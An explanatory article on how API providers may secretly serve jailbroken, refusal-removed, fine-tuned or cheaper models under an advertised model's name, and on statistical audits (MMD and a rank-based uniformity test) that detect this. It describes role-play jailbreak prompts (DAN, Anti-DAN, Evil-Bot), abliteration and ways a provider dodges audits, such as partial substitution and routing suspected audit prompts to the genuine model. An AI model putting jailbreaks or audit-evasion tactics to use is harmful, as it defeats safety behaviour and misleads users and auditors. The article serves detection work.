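# Jailbroken and fine-tuned models served in place of the advertised one: what changes in the output and whether audits detect it

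## What does it mean to serve a jailbroken or fine-tuned model under another model's name?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Most users do not run one themselves. They send a prompt to a company's application programming interface (API), name the model they want, and pay by the amount of text. Some developers publish their models' trained parameters, or "weights", for anyone to download, so several companies may sell access to the same open-weight model. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) examined nine companies that sold access to Meta's Llama models.

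Neither the text a buyer receives nor the invoice shows which model wrote the text. The claimed model is the one the provider names and bills for, and a substitute is any other model the provider uses to answer some or all requests. To check for substitution, an auditor compares the endpoint with a reference model, which is a trusted copy of the claimed model. Compressed copies and cheaper models are the familiar substitutes. A provider can also serve the claimed model with its safety behaviour switched off or after further training. Unlike the cheaper substitutes, these altered versions raise the question of how much a model can change before it no longer counts as the claimed model.

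### From tokens to an output distribution

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each step it computes a number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The serving software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the step.

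A toy model has only three tokens, "Sorry", "Sure" and "Well", and is asked how to pick a lock. If the logits for the first token of its answer are 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, so the answer begins with "Sorry" about two times in three. The temperature setting divides the logits before softmax. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. At 0.5, the logits become 4, 2 and 0 and the probabilities become 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, so "Sorry" is even more likely. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of picking the top token approaches 1.

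The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it. The output distribution is the set of probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt, under fixed sampling settings. For a real model, this set is too large to write down. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, and Gao and colleagues give 250 tokens as a common length for long answers, which allows roughly 10 to the power 1,277 different strings. Only a small number of tokens are plausible at any given position, which makes the problem easier than that figure suggests, but an auditor still has to work from samples.

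### What can stand behind the name

Five kinds of substitute matter here. They differ in how much of the system the provider touches.

| Substitute | What the provider alters | Usual motive |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden jailbreak prompt | The input: a secret instruction in each request makes the model drop its safety behaviour; the weights stay the same | Changed behaviour, error or sabotage |
| Refusal removal ("abliteration") | The weights, slightly: an edit suppresses the tendency to refuse | Changed behaviour, error or sabotage |
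| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | The weights, slightly: further training on example prompts and responses | Changed behaviour, error or sabotage |
| Quantized copy | The weights, slightly: storage at lower numerical precision, such as 8 or 4 bits | Cost |
| Full replacement | Everything: another model answers | Cost |

A hidden jailbreak prompt is easy to confuse with refusal removal, because both can make a model answer questions it used to decline. In the toy example, a secret instruction placed before the user's question might swap the logits of "Sorry" and "Sure", since logits depend on the entire input. The answer would then open with "Sure" with probability 0.665. An edit to the weights might produce the same swap without an added instruction. The user would see no difference, but a check of the weight file alone would detect only the edit.

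The main experiment on these substitutes, in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025), covered four of the five. It tested one detection method on quantized copies, hidden jailbreaking prompts, fine-tuned models and full replacements, but not on refusal removal. The jailbreak was a system prompt, an instruction that the model receives before the user's message, and the model kept its original weights. The fine-tuning used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights frozen.

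The substitutes also differ in who can serve them. Many users buy through a relay, a reseller that passes requests on to another company's model. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *What the Middleman Delivers* that a relay can read each request in plain text and so change the instructions, choose another model or edit the response, while the customer usually cannot inspect what the relay sends to the model. Even a relay with no hardware of its own can therefore add a jailbreak prompt to any model it resells, including closed ones, whereas refusal removal requires access to the model's weights.

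Cost explains the last two rows of the table. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and about 35 at 4 bits, so the quantized copy runs on fewer processors. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a provider that bills for the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 but answers with the 70-billion one. *KBF* (2026) describes how a relay saves money by sending requests to a cheaper model while charging for the advertised one.

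None of this applies to the other three. A fine-tuned or refusal-free model of the same size costs about as much to run as the original, and a hidden prompt makes every request slightly longer. A provider who serves one of these has another reason or does so by mistake. Gao and colleagues mention added functionality as a reason. Cai and colleagues suggest load balancing, where a provider diverts traffic from a busy model to a version fine-tuned on different data. As an example of a mistake, Zhu and colleagues cite a bug report about LM Studio, a program for running models locally, whose server ignored the requested model name whenever only one model was loaded.

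Sabotage is the least documented motive. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites a measurement of 428 relay services, 9 of which inserted malicious tool calls (commands for the user's software to carry out). Those services altered responses but did not replace the model. Zhu and colleagues built their jailbroken and fine-tuned endpoints in the laboratory, so their results bear on whether an audit would notice such a substitute but not on how common it is.

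### The hypothesis under audit

An auditor observes neither motives nor, as a rule, weight files, and so the audit question concerns distributions. Write P(y | x) for the probability that the reference model gives response y to prompt x, and Q(y | x) for the same probability at the endpoint under test, with identical sampling settings. The null hypothesis is

Q(y | x) = P(y | x) for every prompt x and every response y.

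The alternative is that the two differ on at least one prompt. Gao and colleagues call a statistical test of this hypothesis a model equality test.

Zhu and colleagues state the hypothesis that the served model matches the reference on every prompt, which is more than anyone can check. Cai and colleagues restrict it to prompts from the user's own task, which is closer to what an audit covers. The difference matters most for substitutes whose changes are concentrated in one area. A model that departs from the reference only on dangerous requests violates the every-prompt hypothesis, but it will pass an audit made up of recipes and homework questions. A pass is therefore weak evidence, because it shows only that these prompts, in this number, did not reveal a difference.

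Two rates describe how good a test is. The significance level is the false-alarm rate that the auditor accepts in advance. It is usually 5%, which means that about 5 in 100 audits of honest endpoints would end in a wrongful accusation. Power is the probability that the test flags a substitute when there is one. Gao and colleagues report a median power of 77.4% for their best test against a range of altered models, at an average of ten samples per prompt, so in the median case it would miss roughly 23 substitutes in 100. Power needs to be reported with the significance level, because a test that flags every endpoint has perfect power but also accuses every honest provider.

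The size of the difference between two distributions is a separate question from whether a test detects it. A common measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average under P of the logarithm of P/Q. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat, and it is zero when the distributions are equal. In the toy example, swapping the probabilities of "Sorry" and "Sure" gives a KL divergence of 0.42 nats on the first token. A slight change, from 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 to 0.65, 0.26 and 0.09, gives about 0.0006 nats. The divergence adds up along a response, so a change of that size at each of 250 tokens would total 0.15 nats. This is one reason longer answers can carry more evidence.

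A provider can also dilute the evidence. Zhu and colleagues model a dishonest endpoint as a mixture,

Q(y | x) = (1 − q) P(y | x) + q A(y | x),

where A is the substitute's distribution and q the substitution rate, the share of requests that it answers. They allow q to vary with the prompt, so the provider may send suspicious-looking questions to the genuine model. The effect of mixing is steeper than one might expect. If the toy substitute answers one request in ten, the divergence on the first token falls from 0.42 nats to about 0.005, a factor of roughly 90. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, accordingly treat substitution on every request and substitution on a fraction of them as two problems for an auditor.

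### What the auditor can see

At the lowest level of access, the endpoint returns only text, and each response is a single draw from the output distribution. If the toy endpoint answers "Sorry" once, the auditor learns very little, because both versions do that some of the time. Over ten requests, the claimed model would answer "Sorry" six or seven times on average and the substitute two or three, so the auditor can begin to tell them apart.

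Some APIs also return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave the tokens it produced, sometimes with those of the top few alternatives. These are much more informative than the text alone. A single "Sorry" would have a log-probability of −0.41 from the claimed model and −1.41 from the substitute. Real comparisons are less clean because, as Cai and colleagues found, the values differ slightly between software versions and graphics processors even when the weights are the same. Limited availability is the larger obstacle. Of the eleven providers they tabulated in March 2025, four returned no log-probabilities, two returned them for a single token, and none returned more than the top 20. A dishonest provider can also withdraw the feature, or return values from the genuine model whenever it suspects an audit.

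The highest level is access to the served weights or to a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor that can issue signed evidence of the code and data loaded into it. Cai and colleagues consider this hardware the most robust option but note that it works only if the provider installs it. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) proposes the same kind of hardware for relays, so that only the sealed code handles the customer's unencrypted text.

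An outside auditor usually sees only the text an endpoint returns, and at best a few log-probabilities as well. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, treat text-only access as the normal case and do not assume that the endpoint uses the requested temperature. When the claimed model has open weights, the auditor can run a copy for comparison, sample as many responses as the budget allows, and compute the probability that the genuine model would have given to any text the endpoint returned. For a closed model, the only reference is the developer's own API.

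### Equality is a stricter demand than identity

If a provider trains Llama 3 8B on a thousand more examples and serves the result as Llama 3 8B, the served model fails the equality hypothesis, even though most engineers would still call it a Llama because it has the same architecture and nearly the same weights. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, their test flagged such a model more than half the time after only one pass through the new examples.

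Identity methods, often called fingerprinting, try to recognise a model's origin, and their designers want a fingerprint to survive fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues remark that an equality audit needs the opposite. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows the difference between recognising a model's origin and testing whether two models are the same. It compares models by which software tool they pick when several would do the job. Three models in its set, all named Hermes, were made by applying one fine-tuning recipe to three different base models. Each Hermes stayed closer to its own base than to the other two, so its origin was still recognisable, but the same method also told apart every pair among the 36 models in the set.

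Hidden prompts sharpen the disagreement. Wang and colleagues also tested five models with unchanged weights, varying only the system prompt, from a single blank space to a customer-service instruction of about 50 tokens. Across the fifteen combinations of model and prompt, Gao and colleagues' text test rejected equality ten times and Zhu and colleagues' did so eight times. Wang and colleagues count these rejections as false alarms because the model was the claimed one, but under the equality hypothesis they are correct detections because the output distribution had changed. Both readings are defensible. An auditor who cares about jailbreak prompts has good reason to prefer the second, since a perfect identity test would always pass an endpoint jailbroken that way.

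Under strict equality, honest providers would fail too, because they choose default temperatures, apply repetition penalties and add their own system prompts, mostly without documenting any of it. Mei and colleagues therefore replace the single reference distribution with a set of legitimate configurations, and call an endpoint honest if any one of them could have produced its responses. Statisticians call this a composite null hypothesis. It reduces false alarms, but someone has to decide what goes into the set. Mei and colleagues include a default system prompt, and a jailbreak prompt is technically also text that the provider places before the user's message. The two differ in the content of the instruction, which the auditor never sees and has to infer from its effect on the answers.

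## How do tests on returned text decide whether two models are the same?

Two batches of answers from the same model will differ by chance, so an auditor who sees only text must measure how far apart two batches are and estimate how large that difference usually is when the model hasn't changed. Gao and colleagues compare the responses directly with one another. Zhu and colleagues score each response with a reference copy of the claimed model, which the auditor must run, but this method needs only one answer per prompt from the endpoint.

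### The maximum mean discrepancy test

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is a general measure of the distance between two distributions that can be estimated from samples. In the version that Gao and colleagues developed for language models, the auditor sends each prompt several times to the endpoint and several times to the reference model. A function called a kernel then gives a similarity score to every pair of responses to the same prompt. Their preferred choice, the Hamming kernel, counts the positions at which two responses have the same token:

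k(y, y′) = the number of positions i at which yᵢ = y′ᵢ

Padding fills out the shorter response. For one prompt, the MMD is

MMD(P, Q) = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2 E[k(y, z)]

where y and y′ are independent responses from the reference model P, z and z′ are independent responses from the endpoint Q, and E stands for the average. The first two terms measure how closely each model's responses resemble one another, and the last measures how closely they resemble the other model's. If the models are equal, all three averages coincide and the MMD is zero. With several prompts, the auditor averages the result over them.

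For the Hamming kernel, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the two models' probabilities of a token at a given position, summed over all tokens and positions. In the earlier toy model, where the substitute swaps the probabilities of "Sorry" and "Sure", the first position contributes (0.665 − 0.245)² + (0.245 − 0.665)², or about 0.353.

An auditor does not know the endpoint's probabilities, so they have to estimate the averages from samples. Suppose the auditor sends a prompt four times each to the reference model and the endpoint, and all responses are two tokens long. The reference model returns "Sorry no", "Sorry no", "Sorry but" and "Well no". The endpoint returns "Sure try", "Sure try", "Sure use" and "Well try". The six pairs within the reference batch have six matching positions, an average of 1 per pair, and so do the six pairs within the endpoint's batch. Of the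 sixteen pairs between the batches, only "Well no" and "Well try" have a matching position, so the average is 1/16, or 0.0625. The estimated MMD is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.0625 = 1.875.

A permutation test shows whether the observed distance of 1.875 is unusually large. If both sides serve the same model, the labels "reference" and "endpoint" are arbitrary, and shuffling them should not systematically change the distance. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a distance at least as large as the observed one. Eight responses can be split into two groups of four in 70 ways. Only the original split and the same split with the labels swapped reach 1.875, so the p-value is 2/70, or about 0.029, and the auditor rejects equality at the 5% level. With three responses from each side, there would be only 20 splits, so the smallest possible p-value would be 2/20 and the test could never reject at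 the 5% level.

Real audits have too many possible splits to list, so a computer tries a random selection of them. An auditor who can sample freely from the reference model can instead draw both batches from it many times and record how large the distance gets by chance. Gao and colleagues used 1,000 such simulations in their main experiments and found that permutation gave similar power. When they compared full-precision models with themselves, the test raised a false alarm in 4% to 7% of cases, close to the intended 5%.

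The Hamming kernel uses only the frequency of each token at each position, so it misses differences in how tokens are combined. For example, a reference model might answer "yes yes" half the time and "no no" the other half, while a substitute answers "yes no" and "no yes" equally often. Both models produce "yes" half the time at each position, so the MMD is exactly zero and no number of samples would reveal the difference. The kernel is also sensitive to alignment, because one extra character at the start of a response shifts everything after it and eliminates most of the matches.

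Other kernels do not have the first problem. A kernel that counts only exact duplicates can detect any difference between two distributions, given enough samples. But two long answers are almost never identical, so a small sample usually contains no duplicates. When Gao and colleagues compared Llama 3 8B with a 4-bit copy, the Hamming test had a power of 93% and the exact-duplicate test 5%, which is no better than chance. A kernel based on edit distance, which tolerates shifted text, reached only 15%. The argument for the Hamming kernel therefore rests on experimental results, and the changes they tested did alter token frequencies at individual positions.

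For these results, the models continued 25 Wikipedia passages, with an average of ten responses per passage, up to 50 tokens each, at temperature 1. In these tests, the auditor could see the tokens themselves. Most endpoints return ordinary text, and different models divide text into tokens differently, so an auditor often has to compare characters instead. A 50-token answer is roughly 1,000 characters long in this setup, which leaves many more positions to compare. Comparing characters reduced power against the 4-bit copy from 93% to 38%. Raising the number of responses per passage from ten to fifty increased it to about 100%.

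The MMD test needs only samples from the reference model, so an auditor can use it with a closed model, or with an earlier batch of answers from the same endpoint as the reference. If the claimed model's weights are open, the auditor can also use the probabilities it assigns to the returned answers. Gao and colleagues tried several tests that do this. The best of them outperformed the sample-based tests with fewer than 1,000 responses but did worse with more, which surprised them because the extra information from the probabilities should help. They suspected that the approximations needed to make these tests practical had introduced a bias.

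### The rank-based uniformity test

Zhu and colleagues make use of the local copy in another way. Their rank-based uniformity test (RUT) has four steps:

1. Send a prompt once to the endpoint and 100 times to the reference model.
2. Use the reference model to give each of the 101 responses a score.
3. Find where the endpoint's score falls among the 100 reference scores, as a number between 0 and 1.
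4. Repeat this for many prompts and test whether the resulting numbers are spread evenly.

The score is called log-rank. At each position in a response, the reference model ranks its entire vocabulary by probability, given the prompt and the preceding tokens. The token that appears in the response has rank 1 if it was the most probable, 2 if it was the second most probable, and so on. The score is the average of the natural logarithms of these ranks. A five-token answer with ranks 1, 1, 3, 1 and 2 scores (0 + 0 + 1.099 + 0 + 0.693)/5, or about 0.36. An answer in which every token was the most probable scores 0, and unusual wording scores higher.

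The auditor runs the endpoint's answer through the reference model and records where each token ranks among that model's predictions. The resulting score measures how typical the answer would have been for the claimed model, and it can be computed even if another model wrote the text.

For each prompt, the auditor then computes

r = (number of reference scores below the endpoint's + U × number of reference scores equal to it) / 100

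where U is a fresh random number between 0 and 1. If 30 reference scores are lower, 10 are equal and U happens to be 0.4, the rank r is 0.34. Ties are common on simple questions, since a model may give the same short answer dozens of times. Without the random term, tied answers would pile up at a few values and make an honest endpoint look irregular.

### Why an honest endpoint gives even ranks

Suppose first that no scores are tied. If the endpoint serves the claimed model, its response is another draw from the distribution that produced the 100 reference responses, so its score is equally likely to take any place in the order of the 101 scores. The rank r is then equally likely to be 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1.

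Responses can tie in the toy model because a one-token response has only three possible scores: 0 for "Sorry", 0.693 for "Sure" and 1.099 for "Well". With unlimited reference samples, each score would occupy a section of the line from 0 to 1 whose length equals the score's probability under the claimed model, and U would be a random point within the section for the response's score.

| Response | Section of the line | Claimed model: probability ÷ length | Substitute: probability ÷ length |
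|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry" | 0 to 0.665 | 0.665 ÷ 0.665 = 1 | 0.245 ÷ 0.665 = 0.37 |
| "Sure" | 0.665 to 0.910 | 0.245 ÷ 0.245 = 1 | 0.665 ÷ 0.245 = 2.71 |
| "Well" | 0.910 to 1 | 0.090 ÷ 0.090 = 1 | 0.090 ÷ 0.090 = 1 |

The claimed model's ranks fall in each section exactly in proportion to the section's length, so they are uniform. The substitute's ranks fall too rarely in the first section and almost three times too often in the second. Their average is 0.69 instead of 0.5.

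If the two models are the same, the ranks are uniformly distributed for every prompt, whether it asks for a sum or a poem. The auditor can therefore pool the ranks from a hundred unrelated prompts into one test, even though the raw scores would not be comparable.

### When unequal models pass

Uniform ranks imply that the endpoint's scores have the same distribution as the reference model's. They imply the same about the responses themselves only if no two responses to a prompt share a score, and log-rank can give different responses the same score.

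RUT can miss a substitution when different answers get the same score. For example, a two-token answer made of the reference model's top choice followed by its second choice scores 0.347, and so does an answer with those choices in reverse order. If the claimed model gives these answers with probabilities 0.30 and 0.10, and a substitute gives them with probabilities 0.10 and 0.30, a score of 0.347 appears 40% of the time for both models. The ranks stay uniform, so RUT would pass the substitute no matter how many prompts the auditor sent. A reader would notice the change at once if the first answer were a refusal and the second an acceptance.

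The log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability of the entire answer, would separate these two (−1.20 against −2.30), but it could not separate two equally probable answers. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a one-to-one score with a computable distribution is generally unattainable, so they require only that the distribution of scores differ whenever the models do. They support this with experiments but do not prove it for real models. A substitute would go entirely undetected only if its changes cancelled out within each score, on prompt after prompt, which is unlikely to happen by accident in answers of 30 tokens.

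### From ranks to a verdict

To test whether the ranks are even, Zhu and colleagues use the Cramér–von Mises statistic. Sort the n ranks from lowest to highest, call the i-th one r₍ᵢ₎, and compare each with the place it would have if the ranks were perfectly spaced:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎)²

With five prompts, the evenly spaced places are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The table works through two invented endpoints.

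| Even spacing | Endpoint A: rank | Squared gap | Endpoint B: rank | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.0004 | 0.90 | 0.6400 |
| 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.0025 | 0.95 | 0.4225 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.0004 | 0.97 | 0.2209 |
| 0.7 | 0.71 | 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.0841 |
| 0.9 | 0.88 | 0.0004 | 1.00 | 0.0100 |
| **ω², including 1/60** | | **0.02** | | **1.39** |

For large samples, the test statistic of an endpoint that serves the claimed model exceeds about 0.46 only 5% of the time, so 0.46 is the cut-off at the usual significance level. Endpoint A's statistic is far below the cut-off. Endpoint B's is well above it because, on all five prompts, B's answers were less likely under the claimed model than at least 90% of that model's own answers.

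The statistic also rises when the ranks are too low, as they would be if the endpoint's answers were more predictable than the claimed model's, or when they cluster in the middle. If all five ranks were exactly 0.5, ω² would be 0.42, just short of the cut-off. It increases if the same pattern continues over more prompts, and would reach 8.3 with 100 ranks of 0.5.

Zhu and colleagues show that, for small differences, the number of prompts an audit needs to reach a given power is proportional to 1/d². Here d² is the integral of (F(u) − u)² from 0 to 1, and F(u) is the share of the endpoint's ranks below u. For an endpoint that serves the advertised model, F(u) = u.

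When a provider substitutes another model for only a fraction q of requests, F(u) − u shrinks in proportion to q, and d² shrinks in proportion to q². If the provider halves the substitution rate, the auditor therefore needs about four times as many prompts. In the toy case, d² is 0.054 when the substitute answers every request, and 100 prompts give an average ω² of about 5.5. At a substitution rate of 10%, the average is only 0.22, barely above the 0.17 that an honest endpoint produces. The average reaches the cut-off at a substitution rate of about 23%. Real answers contain more than one token and usually provide more evidence for the test.

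The paper also analyses an idealised case in which the probability of the k-th most likely token is proportional to 1/kˢ (Zipf's law). The required number of prompts rises steeply as s grows, because the top token then takes up nearly all the probability and a given shift in s changes few of the tokens drawn. This suggests that prompts with one obvious answer are a poor use of an auditor's queries, although the analysis covers single tokens and not the long sequences of dependent tokens that an endpoint returns.

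### How Zhu and colleagues chose log-rank

RUT can work with any score. Zhu and colleagues compared five: log-rank, log-likelihood, average token rank, the entropy of the reference model's predictions (a measure of how uncertain it was), and the ratio of log-likelihood to log-rank.

They judged each score by its ROC AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen response from the changed model scores above a randomly chosen response from the unchanged one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. In each of 500 trials, they picked 10 prompts, drew 50 responses per prompt from each model, computed the ROC AUC for each prompt and averaged the ten results. Log-rank gave the averages furthest from 0.5 across the comparisons.

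Log-rank probably beat the plain average of token ranks because a single unlikely token affects it less. If one token in a 30-token answer has rank 10,000, it adds 333 to the plain average, outweighing the other 29 tokens, but only 0.31 to the average log-rank.

The published comparisons used to choose the score covered quantized copies, hidden jailbreak prompts, and models running on other hardware or with outside providers. Zhu and colleagues therefore chose the score partly on kinds of substitute they later used to compare RUT with MMD, which gives RUT some advantage on those. Fine-tuned models and full replacements do not appear in the published selection results, so they are a fairer test of the score.

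The second is that the selection used ROC AUC, which favours scores that a substitute pushes up or down over scores whose spread it changes. For any score, the ROC AUC equals the average rank that the changed model's responses would have among the unchanged model's (0.69 in the toy case). If a substitute's ranks bunch around the middle, their average is 0.5, which is the AUC of random guessing, although the Cramér–von Mises statistic could detect the substitute easily.

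### One budget for three tests

In their main experiments, Zhu and colleagues gave each method 100 calls to the endpoint per audit. The prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and ChatGPT. The temperature was 0.5, and responses stopped after 30 tokens.

| Test | Calls to the endpoint | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| RUT | 100 prompts, once each | The rank of each response among 100 reference responses to the same prompt |
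| MMD | 10 prompts, 10 times each | Responses, character by character, with 500 permutations for the p-value |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) | 100 prompts, once each | All log-rank scores from the endpoint with all those from the reference model |

The KS test is a standard way to compare two sets of numbers. For every value, it computes the share of each set at or below that value, and the test statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. Zhu and colleagues built this baseline to use the same responses and scores as RUT, but it pools the raw scores of all prompts, while RUT first ranks each response against answers to the same prompt. Any advantage of RUT over KS must therefore come from the ranking and the statistic applied to it.

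Pooling reduces the test's power because scores vary so much between prompts. Scores are near zero for a question with one obvious answer and higher for an open-ended request, and this variation can hide a small shift that affects every prompt. The variation is probably also why the KS test almost never raises a false alarm. The usual p-value assumes that the two sets of scores are independent random samples, but here both models answer the same 100 prompts, so their pooled scores differ less by chance than independent samples would.

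One check measured false alarms by using the claimed model itself as the "endpoint", running on a different type of graphics processor. Across three models, RUT rejected equality in 6% to 9% of trials, MMD in 8% to 14% and KS in at most 0.4%, compared with an intended rate of 5%. Small numerical differences between the processors may account for some of the excess in RUT and MMD, but the check cannot separate that from imperfect calibration. Either way, the three tests were not quite equally strict, and KS was at a disadvantage because its false-alarm rate was far below the permitted 5%.

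Zhu and colleagues tested MMD on 100 responses from 10 prompts, while Gao and colleagues used 250 responses from 25 prompts in their own experiments. Gao and colleagues found that the test's power rises with the number of prompts, as long as the number of responses rises in step. Zhu and colleagues' comparison therefore shows which method does best on a small budget, but it does not establish how well MMD can do with a larger one.

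Sending each of the 100 prompts only once is also meant to make the audit harder to notice. A provider can notice when the same prompt arrives ten times and answer it with the genuine model, whereas single questions from real conversations resemble ordinary traffic. This advantage is plausible, but Zhu and colleagues say they did not test whether a provider could recognise their audit. RUT makes few calls to the provider but needs more local computing, because 100 prompts require 10,000 reference responses.

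### Reading power AUC

Zhu and colleagues estimated each test's power at substitution rates from 0 to 1, using 500 repetitions of the experiment at each rate. Each estimate is accurate to within about four percentage points. The power AUC is the area under the curve of power against substitution rate, which equals the average power over all those rates.

A simplified curve gives the number an everyday meaning. Suppose that a test has a power of 5%, its false-alarm rate, until the substitution rate reaches some threshold q*, and 100% from there on. The average is then

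power AUC = 0.05 q* + 1 × (1 − q*) = 1 − 0.95 q*

RUT's power AUC for one of the hidden jailbreak prompts was 0.895, which gives a q* of 0.11. The test therefore behaved roughly as if it could detect the substitute once the substitute answered 11 of the 100 requests. A power AUC of 0.05 gives a q* of 1, so the test did no better than chance even when the substitute answered every request. RUT scored close to this, 0.049, on an 8-bit copy of Google's Gemma.

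| Power AUC | Equivalent threshold q* |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 5% of requests |
| 0.895 | 11% |
| 0.75 | 26% |
| 0.50 | 53% |
| 0.25 | 79% |
| 0.05 | never better than chance |

The chance level in this table assumes a 5% false-alarm rate. The KS test's false-alarm rate is close to zero, so an undetectable substitute scores about 0 and the formula becomes 1 − q*.

Real curves rise gradually, and different curves can have the same area. If power climbs in a straight line from 5% to 100%, the power AUC is 0.525, the same as if power jumps from 5% to 100% at a substitution rate of 50%. A test can have a low power AUC and still always detect a provider who substitutes on every request. For example, if power jumps to 100% at a rate of 90%, the power AUC is only 0.145. An auditor who is worried that a reseller has swapped the model outright should therefore look at the power at a substitution rate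 of 100% instead of the curve's average.

The power AUC also depends on the query budget. The number of prompts needed to detect a substitution rate q grows roughly with 1/q², so an audit with 400 calls should detect about half the rate that one with 100 calls can. A threshold of 11% would fall to between 5% and 6%, and the power AUC would rise from 0.895 to about 0.95. Zhu and colleagues did not measure this improvement, which is projected from the theory. The same substitute can therefore have a different power AUC in another study simply because the budget differs.

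Power AUC and ROC AUC values are not comparable, although both have a maximum of 1. Chance is about 0.05 for power AUC and 0.5 for ROC AUC, so a value of 0.5 is respectable for power AUC but no better than chance for ROC AUC. Power AUC measures the power of a complete audit at a fixed false-alarm rate, averaged over substitution rates. The ROC AUC used to choose log-rank was computed on single responses. Other researchers compute ROC AUC for complete audits, where it is the chance that a test gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one. That version has no fixed false-alarm rate, and the changed model usually answers every request.

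The toy substitute can be distinguished only weakly from the claimed model using one response, with an ROC AUC of 0.69. But with a hundred responses, all from the substitute, ω² averages 5.5 against a cut-off of 0.46, and RUT would almost never miss the substitution.

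## How does a hidden jailbreak prompt change the output, and do audits detect it?

Zhu and colleagues tested three hidden jailbreak prompts on two models. Their rank-based test (RUT) detected all three reliably, even when the provider added the prompt to only 11 to 15% of requests. All three prompts give the model a theatrical character to play, which tends to show in answers to harmless questions too. A short, plain instruction may leave fewer traces, but the evidence on such instructions comes from other experiments, none of which used jailbreaks.

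### How hidden text changes an ordinary answer

The weights stay the same, but the model computes the logits for each new token from all the text so far, and that now includes the hidden prompt. If h is the hidden prompt, the endpoint's output distribution is

Q(y | x) = P(y | h, x)

where P is the claimed model. The auditor is comparing one model with itself, once with h in front of the question and once without. The two distributions are equal only if h makes no difference to how the model answers x.

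Role-play jailbreaks assign the model a character and tell it that its usual rules don't apply to that character. The provider may want answers to dangerous requests, but the model also answers ordinary questions in character, such as what to make with rice and eggs. The table compares two invented openings for a reply to that question and gives each token's rank according to the auditor's reference copy.

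| Position | Without the hidden prompt | Rank (logarithm) | With the hidden prompt | Rank (logarithm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | You | 1 (0) | Ha | 400 (5.99) |
| 2 | can | 1 (0) | ! | 1 (0) |
| 3 | make | 1 (0) | Make | 12 (2.48) |
| 4 | fried | 2 (0.69) | fried | 2 (0.69) |
| 5 | rice | 1 (0) | rice | 1 (0) |
| **Log-rank score** | | **0.14** | | **1.83** |

At the endpoint, the hidden prompt has made "Ha" the first choice and moved "You" from first to perhaps thirtieth. The reference copy runs without the hidden prompt, so it still ranks "Ha" 400th. Both answers recommend the same dish, but the second has a much higher score. If each answer continued for another 25 tokens with identical ranks, the difference in score would shrink to 0.28, which could still be large compared with the spread among the claimed model's own answers.

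Most of the evidence is probably in the first few words. The reference model scores each token given the ones before it, so after "Ha!" it assigns a higher probability to text in the same tone, and the rest of the answer scores as less unusual. The experiment stopped responses after 30 tokens, so the opening made up a large part of each score.

The experiment's low temperature of 0.5 also makes the change easier to detect, because it squares each token's probability and then rescales the results. An opening that is 600 times less likely than the top choice at temperature 1 becomes 360,000 times less likely. The claimed model would almost never produce that opening, so an endpoint that produces it regularly stands out.

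### The experiment with three jailbreak prompts

Zhu and colleagues used Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 and Gemma-2-9B-it, two small open-weight models from 2024. They adapted their prompts, Dan, Anti-Dan and Evil-Bot, from Shen and colleagues' collection of jailbreaks shared online. Each test used the usual 100 calls, with ordinary questions from WildChat. The substitution rate here is the share of requests to which the provider adds the hidden prompt. The table gives the power AUC.

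| Prompt | Model | RUT | KS | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dan | Mistral | 0.895 | 0.873 | 0.802 |
| Dan | Gemma | 0.888 | 0.867 | 0.757 |
| Anti-Dan | Mistral | 0.893 | 0.872 | 0.781 |
| Anti-Dan | Gemma | 0.858 | 0.854 | 0.816 |
| Evil-Bot | Mistral | 0.892 | 0.873 | 0.766 |
| Evil-Bot | Gemma | 0.893 | 0.871 | 0.753 |

When the results are converted to the simplified threshold introduced earlier, RUT began to detect the prompt when the provider added it to 11–15% of requests, KS at 13–15%, and MMD at 19–26%. A provider who adds the prompt to every request is far above these thresholds, so any of the three tests should detect it almost every time.

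RUT's scores are close to the highest that an audit of this size can produce. In the ideal case, every jailbroken answer is more unusual than all 100 reference answers, so its rank is always 1. If the provider adds the prompt to a share q of requests, the test statistic for 100 questions then averages about 100q²/3 + 0.18, which reaches the cut-off of 0.46 when q is about 9%. Below this rate, nearly all the answers are genuine and the endpoint usually passes. Averaged over all rates, the power in this ideal case is roughly 0.9. Five of RUT's six scores lie between 0.888 and 0.895, so nearly every jailbroken answer must have ranked close to one end of the scale, presumably the unusual end.

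The KS results support the same conclusion. The KS test came within 0.022 of RUT in all six cases, even though differences between questions can hide a small shift from it. The hidden prompts must therefore have changed the scores by more than the differences between questions did.

Gemma with Anti-Dan is the odd case, with RUT's lowest score and MMD's highest. One possible explanation is that Gemma began many of these answers with the same stock phrase, but this is a guess because the published results don't include the answers. Such repetition would increase MMD's distance, which grows when an endpoint's answers resemble one another. RUT can't detect repetition because it uses only one answer per question.

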